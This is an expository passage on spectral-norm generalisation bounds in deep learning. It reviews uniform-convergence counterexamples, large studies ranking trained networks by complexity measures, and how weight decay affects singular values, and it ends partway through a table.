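The bounds do not always rise with more data. With larger batches, they fell as the training set grew, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that smaller batches add noise to the updates, which moves the weights further.

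With a squared-error loss, which has a minimum at finite weights, the product still grew like n^0.315. This is slower than √n, so the product alone would not make the bound rise, but it would make the bound fall more slowly than the error.

The argument about neighbouring images implies some growth but does not predict its rate. As a training set grows, its closest pair of differently labelled examples can only get closer, which raises the minimum ratio of the product to the margin.

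Another possible cause is that the network produces much higher scores very close to its training examples. The training margins would then be larger than the margins on new data, and a margin bound must allow for this gap even if the predictions generalise well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports little evidence that this explains the failure, and examines the method of proof as a possible cause instead.

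### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The spectral bounds use uniform convergence, meaning they limit the difference between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier for which every such bound fails, even when the class contains only the classifiers that training can produce.

Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2y·u, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D random entries, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and training takes one step of size 1 that increases y times the output for every example. The learned weights for the signal part are then 2n·u, and those for the noise part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

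The output multiplied by y, which is the margin in this setting, has a simple form:

- The signal contributes 2n·u · 2u = 4n/n = 4 for every input.
- For a new input, the noise contributes a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000n, this is about 1, so the classifier is wrong only about 0.004% of the time.
- For a training input, the noise vector is also part of the weights. Its product with itself adds about 32, so the margin is about 36.

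Reversing the noise vector of every training input, while keeping its signal and label, changes the margin to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong.

The altered set is a problem because it is as likely as the original one, since a noise vector and its negative are equally likely. A uniform convergence bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may exclude some training sets, as long as their total probability is at most δ. If δ is 1/4, a random training set is excluded with probability at most 1/4, and so is its altered version. The classifier almost always has a low test error and gets the whole altered set wrong. The probabilities that the original set is excluded, that the altered set is excluded, and that the classifier does not have these errors add up to less than 1, so there is a training set for which none of the three happens. The bound must then cover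 the gap between almost no test error and 100% error on an allowed set, so it cannot be much below 1.

We can check this against a norm bound. The spectral norm of a matrix with a single row is the length of that row, which here is √(4n + 32n) = 6√n. The usual main term of the bound is the input length times the spectral norm, divided by the margin times √n. The inputs have length about 5.66 and the margins are about 36, so this term is 5.66 · 6√n / (36√n) ≈ 0.94. It does not shrink as the number of examples n grows.

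In a second example, a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs was trained to separate two classes that lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong. The boundary between the classes lay between the spheres in most places, but near each training point it bulged past the other class's sphere. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities, which hardly affect the test error but make uniform convergence fail.

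### Replies to the construction

Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of their proof. It concerns bounds on the absolute difference between training and test error, so it would not apply to a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. However, they say that existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

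*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replaces the classifier with a surrogate, a similar classifier for which uniform convergence does hold. The original's error is then the surrogate's error plus the differences between the two, which other methods must control. In the paper's example, the inputs are strings of bits and the classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. Every uniform bound for this classifier is close to 1. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training input at random, so it depends less on the exact training set. With 50,000 examples, 100-bit inputs and k = 25, the paper's formula bounds the generalisation gap at about 0.02.

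This makes uniform convergence work in the example, but only because the problem is simple enough for us to see which information the surrogate should discard. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier gives a good bound for the reduced classifier, but would not fully explain why the original generalises.

Another approach is to bound the error only of functions with zero error on the training set in question. The bound then need not cover the classifier on the altered set, because the classifier gets all of that set wrong. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves that in one linear setting a low norm and zero training error together are enough for generalisation, though neither is enough alone. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this approach to all linear regression predictors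 that fit the training data exactly and have a sufficiently low norm. For models that combine random features, *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) finds a setting where such a bound has the same order of magnitude as the true error. These results support norms as an explanation of generalisation, but for models much simpler than a deep network.

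Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure on the two spheres to the bias in the output layer. If a ReLU network has no biases, making an input 1.1 times as long makes its output 1.1 times as large, so the output's sign cannot change between the spheres. For infinitely wide networks, they derive a number that grows with the size of the output bias and with the number of examples, n. For radii 1 and 1.11, the network gets all the moved points wrong when this number is below 9.1 and all of them right when it is above 10.1. The number approaches 19.2 as n grows, so enough data always removes the problem, and a larger bias reduces the number of examples needed. They saw the same change in a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units as they increased the bias.

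Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the spheres do not reveal a deeper problem with neural networks, because the classes differ only in distance from the origin, which is unusual in real data. Their explanation does not affect the proof for the linear classifier or explain why the bounds rose with more data on MNIST. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list negative and positive results and consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks avoid overfitting.

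### Learning curves plotted against spectral complexity

More recent experiments give the measure a different role. D'Amico and colleagues recorded the spectral complexity after every epoch and plotted the test error against it, instead of against time. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet and a Vision Transformer (ViT, which applies attention to patches of an image) on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 48,000 examples. Without weight decay, the spectral complexity always grew during training, so each run traced a curve from left to right. Two patterns appeared:

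1. Early in training, the curves for different numbers of examples coincided. The test error fell as λ^(−γ₁), plus a constant, where λ is the spectral complexity.
2. Each curve later left this common path and reached its lowest error at a complexity that grew with the number of examples as n^γ₂, plus a constant.

Dividing each curve's error and complexity by their values at its lowest point brought the curves for large n onto a single curve. The curves did not coincide when plotted against the number of epochs.

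The two exponents together predict how the lowest test error depends on the amount of data. If the error falls as λ^(−γ₁) and the best λ grows as n^γ₂, the lowest error should fall as n^(−γ₁γ₂). D'Amico and colleagues compared this prediction with the exponent they measured directly:

| Network and data | γ₂ | Predicted exponent γ₁γ₂ | Measured exponent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
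| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ViT, MNIST | 3.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Most of the predictions are close. The largest discrepancy, for the ViT on MNIST, is 2.3 times the stated uncertainty. The separate exponents are less meaningful than their product. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, for example, a γ₂ of 18.4 would mean that doubling the data multiplies the best complexity by about 350,000, apart from the constant.

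D'Amico and colleagues also tried four other norms on CIFAR-10: the sum of the absolute weights, the Frobenius norm, the sum of the column lengths and the plain product of spectral norms. All four made the curves collapse, so the collapse is not specific to spectral complexity, but they failed to predict the exponent. The plain product predicted 0.641 for the ResNet, against a measured 0.500 ± 0.011, and 0.081 for the CNN, against a measured 0.181. It came close for the ViT, predicting 0.193 against a measured 0.175.

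This is weaker evidence for the correction factor in the spectral complexity than it first seems. The measured exponent for the CNN on CIFAR-10 was 0.181 in the comparison of norms but 0.25 in the main experiment, which used a slightly different set of training sizes. The spectral complexity's prediction of 0.28 comes from the main experiment, so the two predictions have to be compared with different measured exponents. The ResNet result is the clearest evidence against the plain product.

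The patterns also appeared with moderate weight decay and, for the CNN, with SGD instead of the Adam optimiser. All the deep networks were image classifiers of a fixed size, so the experiments did not test the effect of changing width or depth. A single-layer perceptron showed the patterns with the logistic loss but not with the squared error.

### Why the curves can collapse while the bound rises

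D'Amico and colleagues make the curves collapse by dividing the spectral complexity by its value at the lowest point of each curve. This removes any growth with n, so the curves can coincide whether the best complexity stays constant or grows like n^1.32. The bound uses the undivided complexity, so growth with n makes the bound larger.

The main term of the bound is proportional to the spectral complexity divided by both the margin and √n. For the CNN on CIFAR-10, the complexity at the lowest error grows like n^1.32, so with a fixed margin the main term would grow roughly like n^0.82. For the main term to fall as fast as the measured error, n^(−0.25), the margin would have to grow roughly like n^1.07, but in Nagarajan and Kolter's networks the median margin grew only like n^0.2. With a fixed margin, the main term would rise in eight of the nine combinations in the table and stay level for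 the ResNet on MNIST.

Test error can also fall as complexity grows, because the main term limits only the gap between training and test error. Early in training, both errors fall while the gap may widen, and spectral complexity mainly measures how far the network has progressed in fitting the data.

In the perceptron, whether a larger spectral norm goes with a lower or higher error depends on what changes. Let α be the number of examples per input dimension and λ the length of the weight vector, which is also its spectral norm. D'Amico and colleagues show that for large α the error is proportional to 1/√(αλ) as long as λ is large but well below α. At a fixed α, the error therefore falls at first as λ grows, but it rises once λ passes an optimal value. This optimal λ grows in proportion to α, and the lowest error shrinks like 1/α, so across training sets of different sizes, the best classifiers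 with larger norms have lower errors. With random labels, by contrast, the number of examples stays the same while the task gets harder, so a larger norm goes with a larger error.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, find the same ambiguity in regression with random features. They write the test error as a constant times n^(−a)·N^b, where n is the number of examples and N measures the size of the learned weights, and show that b can be positive or negative. Even when n is fixed, the norm does not determine the error, because a model with fewer parameters than examples can have the same norm as a model with more, and the larger model has the lower error.

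## Testing the measure across many trained networks

The experiments in the last section mostly changed one thing at a time, such as the labels or the number of examples. It is harder to predict which of several finished networks will do best on new data when all of them fit the training data and they may differ in depth, width, learning rate and much else. Since 2019, several groups have trained thousands of networks to find out which measures can predict this. Spectral measures have done badly. In the first of these large tests, networks with larger spectral complexity tended to generalise better.

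### How to score a measure

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for these tests in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose a few values for each of several hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and trained one network for every combination. They then ranked the networks by the measure and by the generalisation gap, and compared the two rankings.

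Kendall's τ scores how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Take four networks:

| Network | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 12% |
| C | 5 | 15% |
| D | 7 | 20% |

Of the six pairs, only A and B are in opposite order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs that the measure orders correctly is (1 + τ)/2. Because τ depends only on order, it stays the same if we square a positive measure, take its logarithm, or multiply a bound by a constant such as 4,000. Being vacuous therefore does not in itself lower a bound's τ.

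All the networks should stop training at the same loss. If they stop after the same number of epochs, some will have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone will then predict the generalisation gap well. Jiang and colleagues stopped each network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and discarded those that did not reach it. Because they estimated the loss from samples of the data, small differences remained, and even these had a τ of 0.15 with the gap. They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Networks trained with it fit the training data less closely and generalise better, so a measure could score well just by separating them from the other networks.

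A high τ can still be misleading. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure that responds only to depth, and is random among networks of equal depth, would reach a τ of 0.36 in their population because depth had a large effect on the gap. They therefore added a second score, Ψ. For each hyperparameter, they grouped networks that differed only in that hyperparameter (three networks per group for dropout), computed τ within each group, and averaged over the groups. Ψ is the mean of these averages across all the hyperparameters. The measure that responds only to depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

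Training is noisy, so even a very good measure would not score 1. Ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave a τ of 0.71 and a Ψ of 0.49. Ψ is lower because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, so a little noise can reorder them.

### The spectral measures rank networks backwards

The main experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven hyperparameters over three values each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. All were Network-in-Network convolutional networks, with 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutions. The other hyperparameters were width, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, the optimiser (SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp) and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Repeating the experiment five times and running it once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers,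 brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

The spectral complexity in this test is the convolutional bound of Pitas and colleagues, not exactly Bartlett and colleagues' R_A. Its main part is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, times a sum over layers, divided by the squared margin. Each term of the sum is the squared Frobenius distance of a layer's weights from a reference, divided by their squared spectral norm. With a zero reference, the sum is the total of the stable ranks. The margin is the 10th percentile of the training margins. Before measuring, Jiang and colleagues folded each batch normalisation layer into the preceding convolution.

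The table gives the correlation with the generalisation gap when only one hyperparameter varies, then the two summary scores. The last column shows the study's best measure, a form of sharpness. This measure is based on how far an adversary can shift each weight, in proportion to the weight's size, before the training error reaches 10%.

| What varies | Spectral complexity, initial weights as reference | Spectral complexity, zero reference | Product of norms | Product over margin | Sum of stable ranks | Sharpness |
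|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.31 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.85 | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.72 | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.90 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.31 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
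| Ψ | −0.51 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Overall τ | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

All four spectral measures have a negative τ in every row. The plain product has an overall τ of −0.56, so it orders only about 22% of the pairs correctly. Dividing by the margin makes almost no difference here, although it removed the growth of the product during long training in Bartlett and colleagues' experiments.

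The result is also stable. Across the five repetitions, Ψ for the spectral measures had a standard deviation of about 0.005. On SVHN, spectral complexity with the initial weights as reference had a τ of −0.63. For networks that stopped at the looser loss of 0.1, τ was −0.43.

The measure does not rise and fall with the generalisation gap, which was its remaining use because the theorems' bounds are vacuous for networks like these. These results do not contradict the theorems.

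### Where the negative correlation comes from

Depth has the strongest effect. In this population, deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps. They also had larger products of norms, since the product contains 7 norms for the shallowest networks and 25 for the deepest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may not be enough to capture a network's capacity.

They also tried a version that treats depth differently, L·P^(2/L), where P is the product of the L norms. This is the sum of the squared norms after the layers have been rescaled to have equal norms. Among networks of the same depth, it increases with P, so the other six rows do not change. In the depth row, the correlation changes from −0.91 to +0.91. The result for depth therefore depends on how we compare products with different numbers of factors, and it is weak evidence for or against the spectral norm.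 The overall τ rises to 0.10, but Ψ is still negative, at −0.22, because of the other six hyperparameters.

More dropout reduced the generalisation gap in nearly every group of networks, but it also went with larger norms. Jiang and colleagues conclude that dropout may be partly responsible for the growth of the norms, which is unexpected because a larger norm is supposed to mean a greater capacity to overfit. The stopping rule may contribute, since networks with more dropout tended to need more steps to bring the loss down to 0.1, and weights can keep growing during training. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also went with smaller gaps and larger products, which fits Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that smaller batches raised the spectral bounds while slightly lowering the test error.

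The two parts of the spectral complexity, the sum of stable ranks and the product of norms, behave differently. The sum of stable ranks has a positive correlation for five of the seven hyperparameters, including 0.67 for weight decay and 0.74 for the learning rate. It fails badly only for depth, probably because deeper networks add more terms to the sum. The average correlation over the other six hyperparameters is 0.43 for the stable ranks and −0.41 for the product of norms. The product dominates the combined measure because it varies over a much wider range.

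The distance between the trained and initial weights had a τ of −0.26 with the generalisation gap, while the size of the trained weights had a τ of 0.07. The negative correlation contradicts theories that expect solutions closer to the starting point to generalise better. Weight decay might explain it, because it pulls the weights towards zero and away from their starting point, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay.

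### Predictive without being a cause

A measure with a τ of −0.58 carries a lot of information. If we reversed its sign, it would beat sharpness on overall τ and nearly match it on Ψ. Jiang and colleagues quantified this information with a score that ignores the direction of the correlation. We start out uncertain which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, and the score is the share of that uncertainty that disappears when we learn which network has the larger measure. To exclude measures that only stand in for a hyperparameter, they recomputed the score with up to two hyperparameters already known and kept the lowest value.

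The spectral complexity with the initial weights as reference scored 0.056, slightly above the best sharpness measure at 0.054. A random ranking scored 0.0001, and the true generalisation gap with 2 points of noise scored 0.16. Most of the information in the spectral complexity came from depth, as its score fell from 0.25 with no hyperparameters known to 0.12 with depth known.

This test is only a step towards finding causes. A more direct test would add the measure to the loss and check whether the generalisation gap shrinks, but Jiang and colleagues point out two problems. The penalty may make training harder for reasons unrelated to complexity. The optimiser may also already be keeping the measure small, in which case a penalty that has no effect does not show that the measure is irrelevant.

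Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, use support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, to show how a norm can predict error without causing it. The length of the learned weight vector gives a valid bound on the error, and this bound can be close to the true error. But rescaling the weights changes the length without changing any prediction. The length depends on both the data and the training rule, so it is informative only while the training rule stays the same.

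### From the average to the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging a measure's results across situations. A measure that is right in 90% of situations and always wrong in the other 10% has a good average, but it is false as a theory of generalisation, and the average does not show where it fails. They propose judging a measure by its worst case instead.

They varied five hyperparameters: learning rate, depth, width, dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and the number of training examples. This gave 1,000 combinations, and they trained each with ten random seeds. The networks were again of the Network-in-Network type, trained to a loss of 0.01, but with SGD only and without dropout or weight decay. They divided each of the 24 measures by the square root of the number of examples, as the bounds do. The test works as follows:

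1. Take two combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, for example depth 3 and depth 4 with everything else equal. Dziugaite and colleagues call such a pair an environment.
2. Compare each of the ten networks from one side with each of the ten from the other, which gives 100 comparisons.
3. Drop comparisons in which the gaps are too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images. Their rule requires a difference of about 2 percentage points, and larger differences count for more.
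4. Compute the sign-error, the weighted share of the remaining comparisons that the measure gets wrong.
5. Report the largest sign-error over all environments.

An average sign-error corresponds to (1 − Ψ)/2, so the Ψ of −0.48 that Jiang and colleagues reported for the product of norms is equivalent to an average sign-error of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

Each of the 24 measures had a worst-case sign-error of 1, meaning that it was wrong in every comparison in at least one environment. One bad environment among thousands is enough to fail this criterion, so Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point for finding out where each measure goes wrong. They therefore also report the 90th percentile and the mean. Some measures do much better on these, but the spectral measures do not. The spectral measures' poor average performance is one of the few findings that agree with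 Jiang and colleagues' study.

Dziugaite and colleagues first computed the norms with Yoshida and Miyato's reshaped-kernel shortcut and then switched to the exact Fourier method, and their findings did not noticeably change. The shortcut gives wrong values, as its errors on ResNet-18 show, but its errors are similar for networks of similar shape, so it may rank them almost the same way as the exact method.

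Other results depended more on which networks were in the population:

- **Width.** Of 4,000 environments, only 328 remained after the noise filter, because making these networks wider barely changed their error. No measure was reliable on the rest. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such noise, so some of their low scores for width may only reflect it.
- **Depth.** No measure did much better than a coin flip on average for CIFAR-10, although several had done well in the earlier study. One sharpness measure worked when depth changed from 3 to 4 blocks and failed completely from 4 to 5.
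- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the other kinds when only the learning rate changed, while in Jiang and colleagues' study the spectral ones were strongly negative there. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and these did not, which may explain part of the difference.
- **Number of examples.** Most measures predicted the effect correctly, but some products of Frobenius norms grew with more data in small, shallow networks.

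Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap, in addition to ranking networks by it. For each measure, they fitted the straight line that minimised the worst error over all 1,000 combinations. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and the best were path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness.

### Equal test error, very different norms

A measure should not change much when the network's performance stays the same. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many generalisation measures are fragile. They change the optimiser or the learning rate, check that the test error stays about the same, and see how much the measure changes.

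The path norm, the best of the norm-based measures in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, changed by orders of magnitude with the optimiser and learning rate when a ResNet-50 was trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), although the test error changed little. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude.

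Spectral measures behaved similarly. On FashionMNIST, the spectral distance between the final and initial weights of a DenseNet-121 fell and then rose sharply at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.01 it changed in only one direction. In a ResNet-50 that had reached 100% training accuracy, Adam kept increasing this distance, whereas SGD with momentum slowly reduced it.

Zhang and Louis suspect that different optimisers reach different solutions. They earlier proved a version of this for linear regression, where the same norm can keep growing with the number of examples or level off, depending on which solution the training method tends to find.

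The paper defines the conditional measure spread to quantify this. It is the median absolute difference in the natural logarithm of the measure, taken over all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most 1 percentage point. If the spread is s, two such networks typically differ in the measure by a factor of e^s. The runs covered seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds, on two datasets and three architectures. The table shows the median spread over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

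| Measure | Spread | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Square root of the summed stable ranks | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Geometric mean of the spectral norms | 0.857 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Spectral distance from the initial weights | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Spectral complexity, zero reference | 65.1 | 10²⁸ |
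| Product of spectral norms over margin | 65.3 | 10²⁸ |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 10²⁸ |

A second score subtracts the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed. For the product of spectral norms, this score is 73.8, so the variation comes from the hyperparameters, not chance. The product was most stable for the small Network-in-Network models, with a factor of about 38 on CIFAR-10, and least stable for DenseNet-121.

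The factor of 10²⁸ makes the product of the norms look worse than it is, mostly because differences compound across layers. A factor of 2.4 per layer becomes about 10¹⁹ over 50 layers. Multiplying a measure by a constant leaves its spread unchanged, but squaring the measure doubles the spread. Within one architecture the number of layers is fixed, so the product of the norms and their geometric mean rank the networks identically, yet their spreads are 65.5 and 0.857. The spread of the geometric mean is more useful. Two networks with the same test error typically differ by a factor of 2.4 in the average size of their layers' norms, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of which network is better.

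Zhang and Louis also trained a normalised network in two ways that produce the same function at every step but weights of very different size. One of them raises the learning rate exponentially while adjusting the weight decay. The path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed. Folding batch normalisation into the weights before measuring, as Jiang and colleagues did, removes this problem because the stored standard deviations grow with the weights and cancel their scale.

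They answer three objections:

- **Optimisers do affect generalisation, so a measure should respond to them.** Zhang and Louis agree when the learned function changes. Their complaint concerns measures that swing while the test error and the predictions stay essentially the same. But many of their comparisons match only the test error, and two networks with equal error can still compute different functions, so this reply is strongest for the pair of training schedules with identical functions.
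- **Better versions of the measures already correct for scale.** They reply that their tests included versions normalised by the margin or by the initial weights, and that these changed direction too.
- **Their preferred alternative ignores training altogether.** This alternative is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty, while a standard PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same value for all three. But it cannot register a change of optimiser, so its stability is guaranteed in advance. They accept this and offer the bound as a reference point for other measures.

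As Zhang and Louis note, a stable measure is not necessarily a good predictor of generalisation. The number of parameters, for example, has a perfect stability score but predicts generalisation poorly. The stable ranks are more interesting because they are nearly as stable, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment their sum also correlated with generalisation in the expected direction for most hyperparameters.

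### Test data from a different source

All of these tests drew the training and test images from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (independent and identically distributed), Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rankings hold when the test images come from a different distribution. They trained networks with more than 10,000 hyperparameter configurations and computed more than 40 measures, including the sum and the product of the spectral norms.

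Nakai and colleagues trained one set of networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on corrupted or perturbed ones. They produced the other set by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS and VLCS, two collections that combine images from several sources, and tested these networks on a source left out of training.

On CIFAR-10, many of the norm and margin measures were negatively correlated with the gap on both the ordinary and the altered images. So Jiang and colleagues' finding carries over to more architectures and to shifted data, at least for this family of measures as a whole. The exception was when only weight decay varied. Many norm and margin measures then made fewer sign errors than most other kinds of measure on ordinary test images, but measures based on gradients, calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy)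 and information criteria did better on corrupted images.

Sharpness, the strongest predictor in the earlier studies, correlated positively with the generalisation gap for networks trained from scratch but negatively for pretrained networks. Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network is already in a flat region, and that adapting to a new task may require moving to a sharper point within it.

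Nakai and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs, not to a common loss, so some of the correlations may reflect how well each network fitted its training data. Jiang and colleagues' stopping rule was meant to prevent this problem. Nakai and colleagues advise against selecting models with any single measure.

### Judging published models from their weights

The training data for a published model is often unavailable, so margins and sharpness cannot be computed, and there may be only the weights to work with. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested what the weights alone can predict, using hundreds of published vision and language models.

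One of Martin and colleagues' measures is the logarithm of the spectral norm, averaged over layers. This equals the logarithm of the norms' geometric mean, so it ranks models of the same depth in the same order as the product of the norms. Other measures use the whole spectrum. For a trained layer with weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW often follow a power law, meaning that the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls roughly as λ^(−α). Martin and colleagues fit the exponent α for each layer, and their main measure is α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers.

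Among well-trained models of the same family, the norms correlated well with the reported accuracy, but they often failed to separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. For example, the original GPT and the small version of GPT-2 have similar architectures, but GPT-2 was trained on more and better data. GPT has the smaller average log spectral norm, so ranking the two by this measure would wrongly put GPT ahead. The power-law measures ranked models within a family more accurately and were also better for identifying poorly trained ones.

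## What weight decay does to the largest singular value, in theory

Jiang and colleagues found that, among networks that differed only in weight decay, the sum of the stable ranks followed the generalisation gap, but the products of spectral norms did not. Simple models of training help explain this, because in them a larger weight decay coefficient λ can lower a layer's spectral norm, lower its stable rank, or only change the scale of its weights, depending on the architecture and the optimiser.

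Unless stated otherwise, the weight decay penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, and η is the learning rate.

### A ceiling from the objective

If all the weights of a classifier are zero, every one of its k classes gets the same score. The cross-entropy loss is then ln k and the penalty is zero. If training ends with a lower total than this, the penalty alone must be below ln k, because the loss is never negative:

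(λ/2) · (f₁² + … + f_L²) ≤ ln k

Here fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so every layer satisfies

σ ≤ √(2 ln k / λ)

For 10 classes and λ = 0.0005, the ceiling is about 96. This constrains little, since the largest ResNet-18 norm listed earlier was 15.9. The layers share the same budget, so they cannot all reach 96, but three layers could still have norms of 55 each, with a product of about 170,000. Lowering the ceiling to 10 would take λ ≈ 0.046, about 90 times as much decay.

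A tighter limit holds where training has converged, so that the pull of the penalty exactly cancels the pull of the loss. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, study this case for two classes and networks whose output scales in proportion to each layer's weights, such as ReLU networks without biases. They show that

λ · fᵢ² = average over the training examples of z/(1 + e^z)

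where z is the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all layers have the same Frobenius norm. It also never exceeds 0.28, which gives a ceiling of 23.6 for λ = 0.0005, against 52.7 from the first argument with two classes.

The actual norm can be far below either upper bound, and it may barely change with λ. In a network of three linear layers with one weight w each, trained on inputs of +1 or −1 that equal their labels, every example has z = w³, and the condition becomes w = λ(1 + e^(w³)).

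| λ | Weight w in each layer | Product of norms | z for every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.03 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.005 | 1.81 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A hundredfold increase in λ lowers each layer's norm by only a quarter, because the cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the scores grow. The product of the norms divided by z, which is the quantity that matters for the generalisation bound, is 1 in every row. This fits what Bartlett and colleagues saw when they varied weight decay, although their network was far more complicated.

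### Two linear layers: subtracting λ

With a squared-error loss and two layers without a nonlinearity, the effect on every singular value has an exact formula. Let T be the matrix that the product W₂W₁ should equal, and minimise

½‖W₂W₁ − T‖² + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

where all the norms are Frobenius norms. Many pairs of layers have the same product Z, and the penalty favours the pair with the smallest weights. A short argument in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows how small the penalty can get. The sum of the singular values of Z, called its nuclear norm, is at most ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖, which is at most ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²). *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) gives the pair that attains this minimum, in which each layer takes the square roots of the singular values of Z. The problem therefore becomes

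½‖Z − T‖² + λ · (sum of the singular values of Z)

The best Z keeps the singular directions of T. For each singular value t of T, the corresponding value z minimises ½(z − t)² + λz. The minimum is at z = t − λ, or at z = 0 if t is smaller than λ. So weight decay subtracts λ from each singular value of the product, stopping at zero, and each layer has the singular values √z.

For a T with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5:

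| λ | Singular values of the product | Singular values of each layer | Stable rank of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
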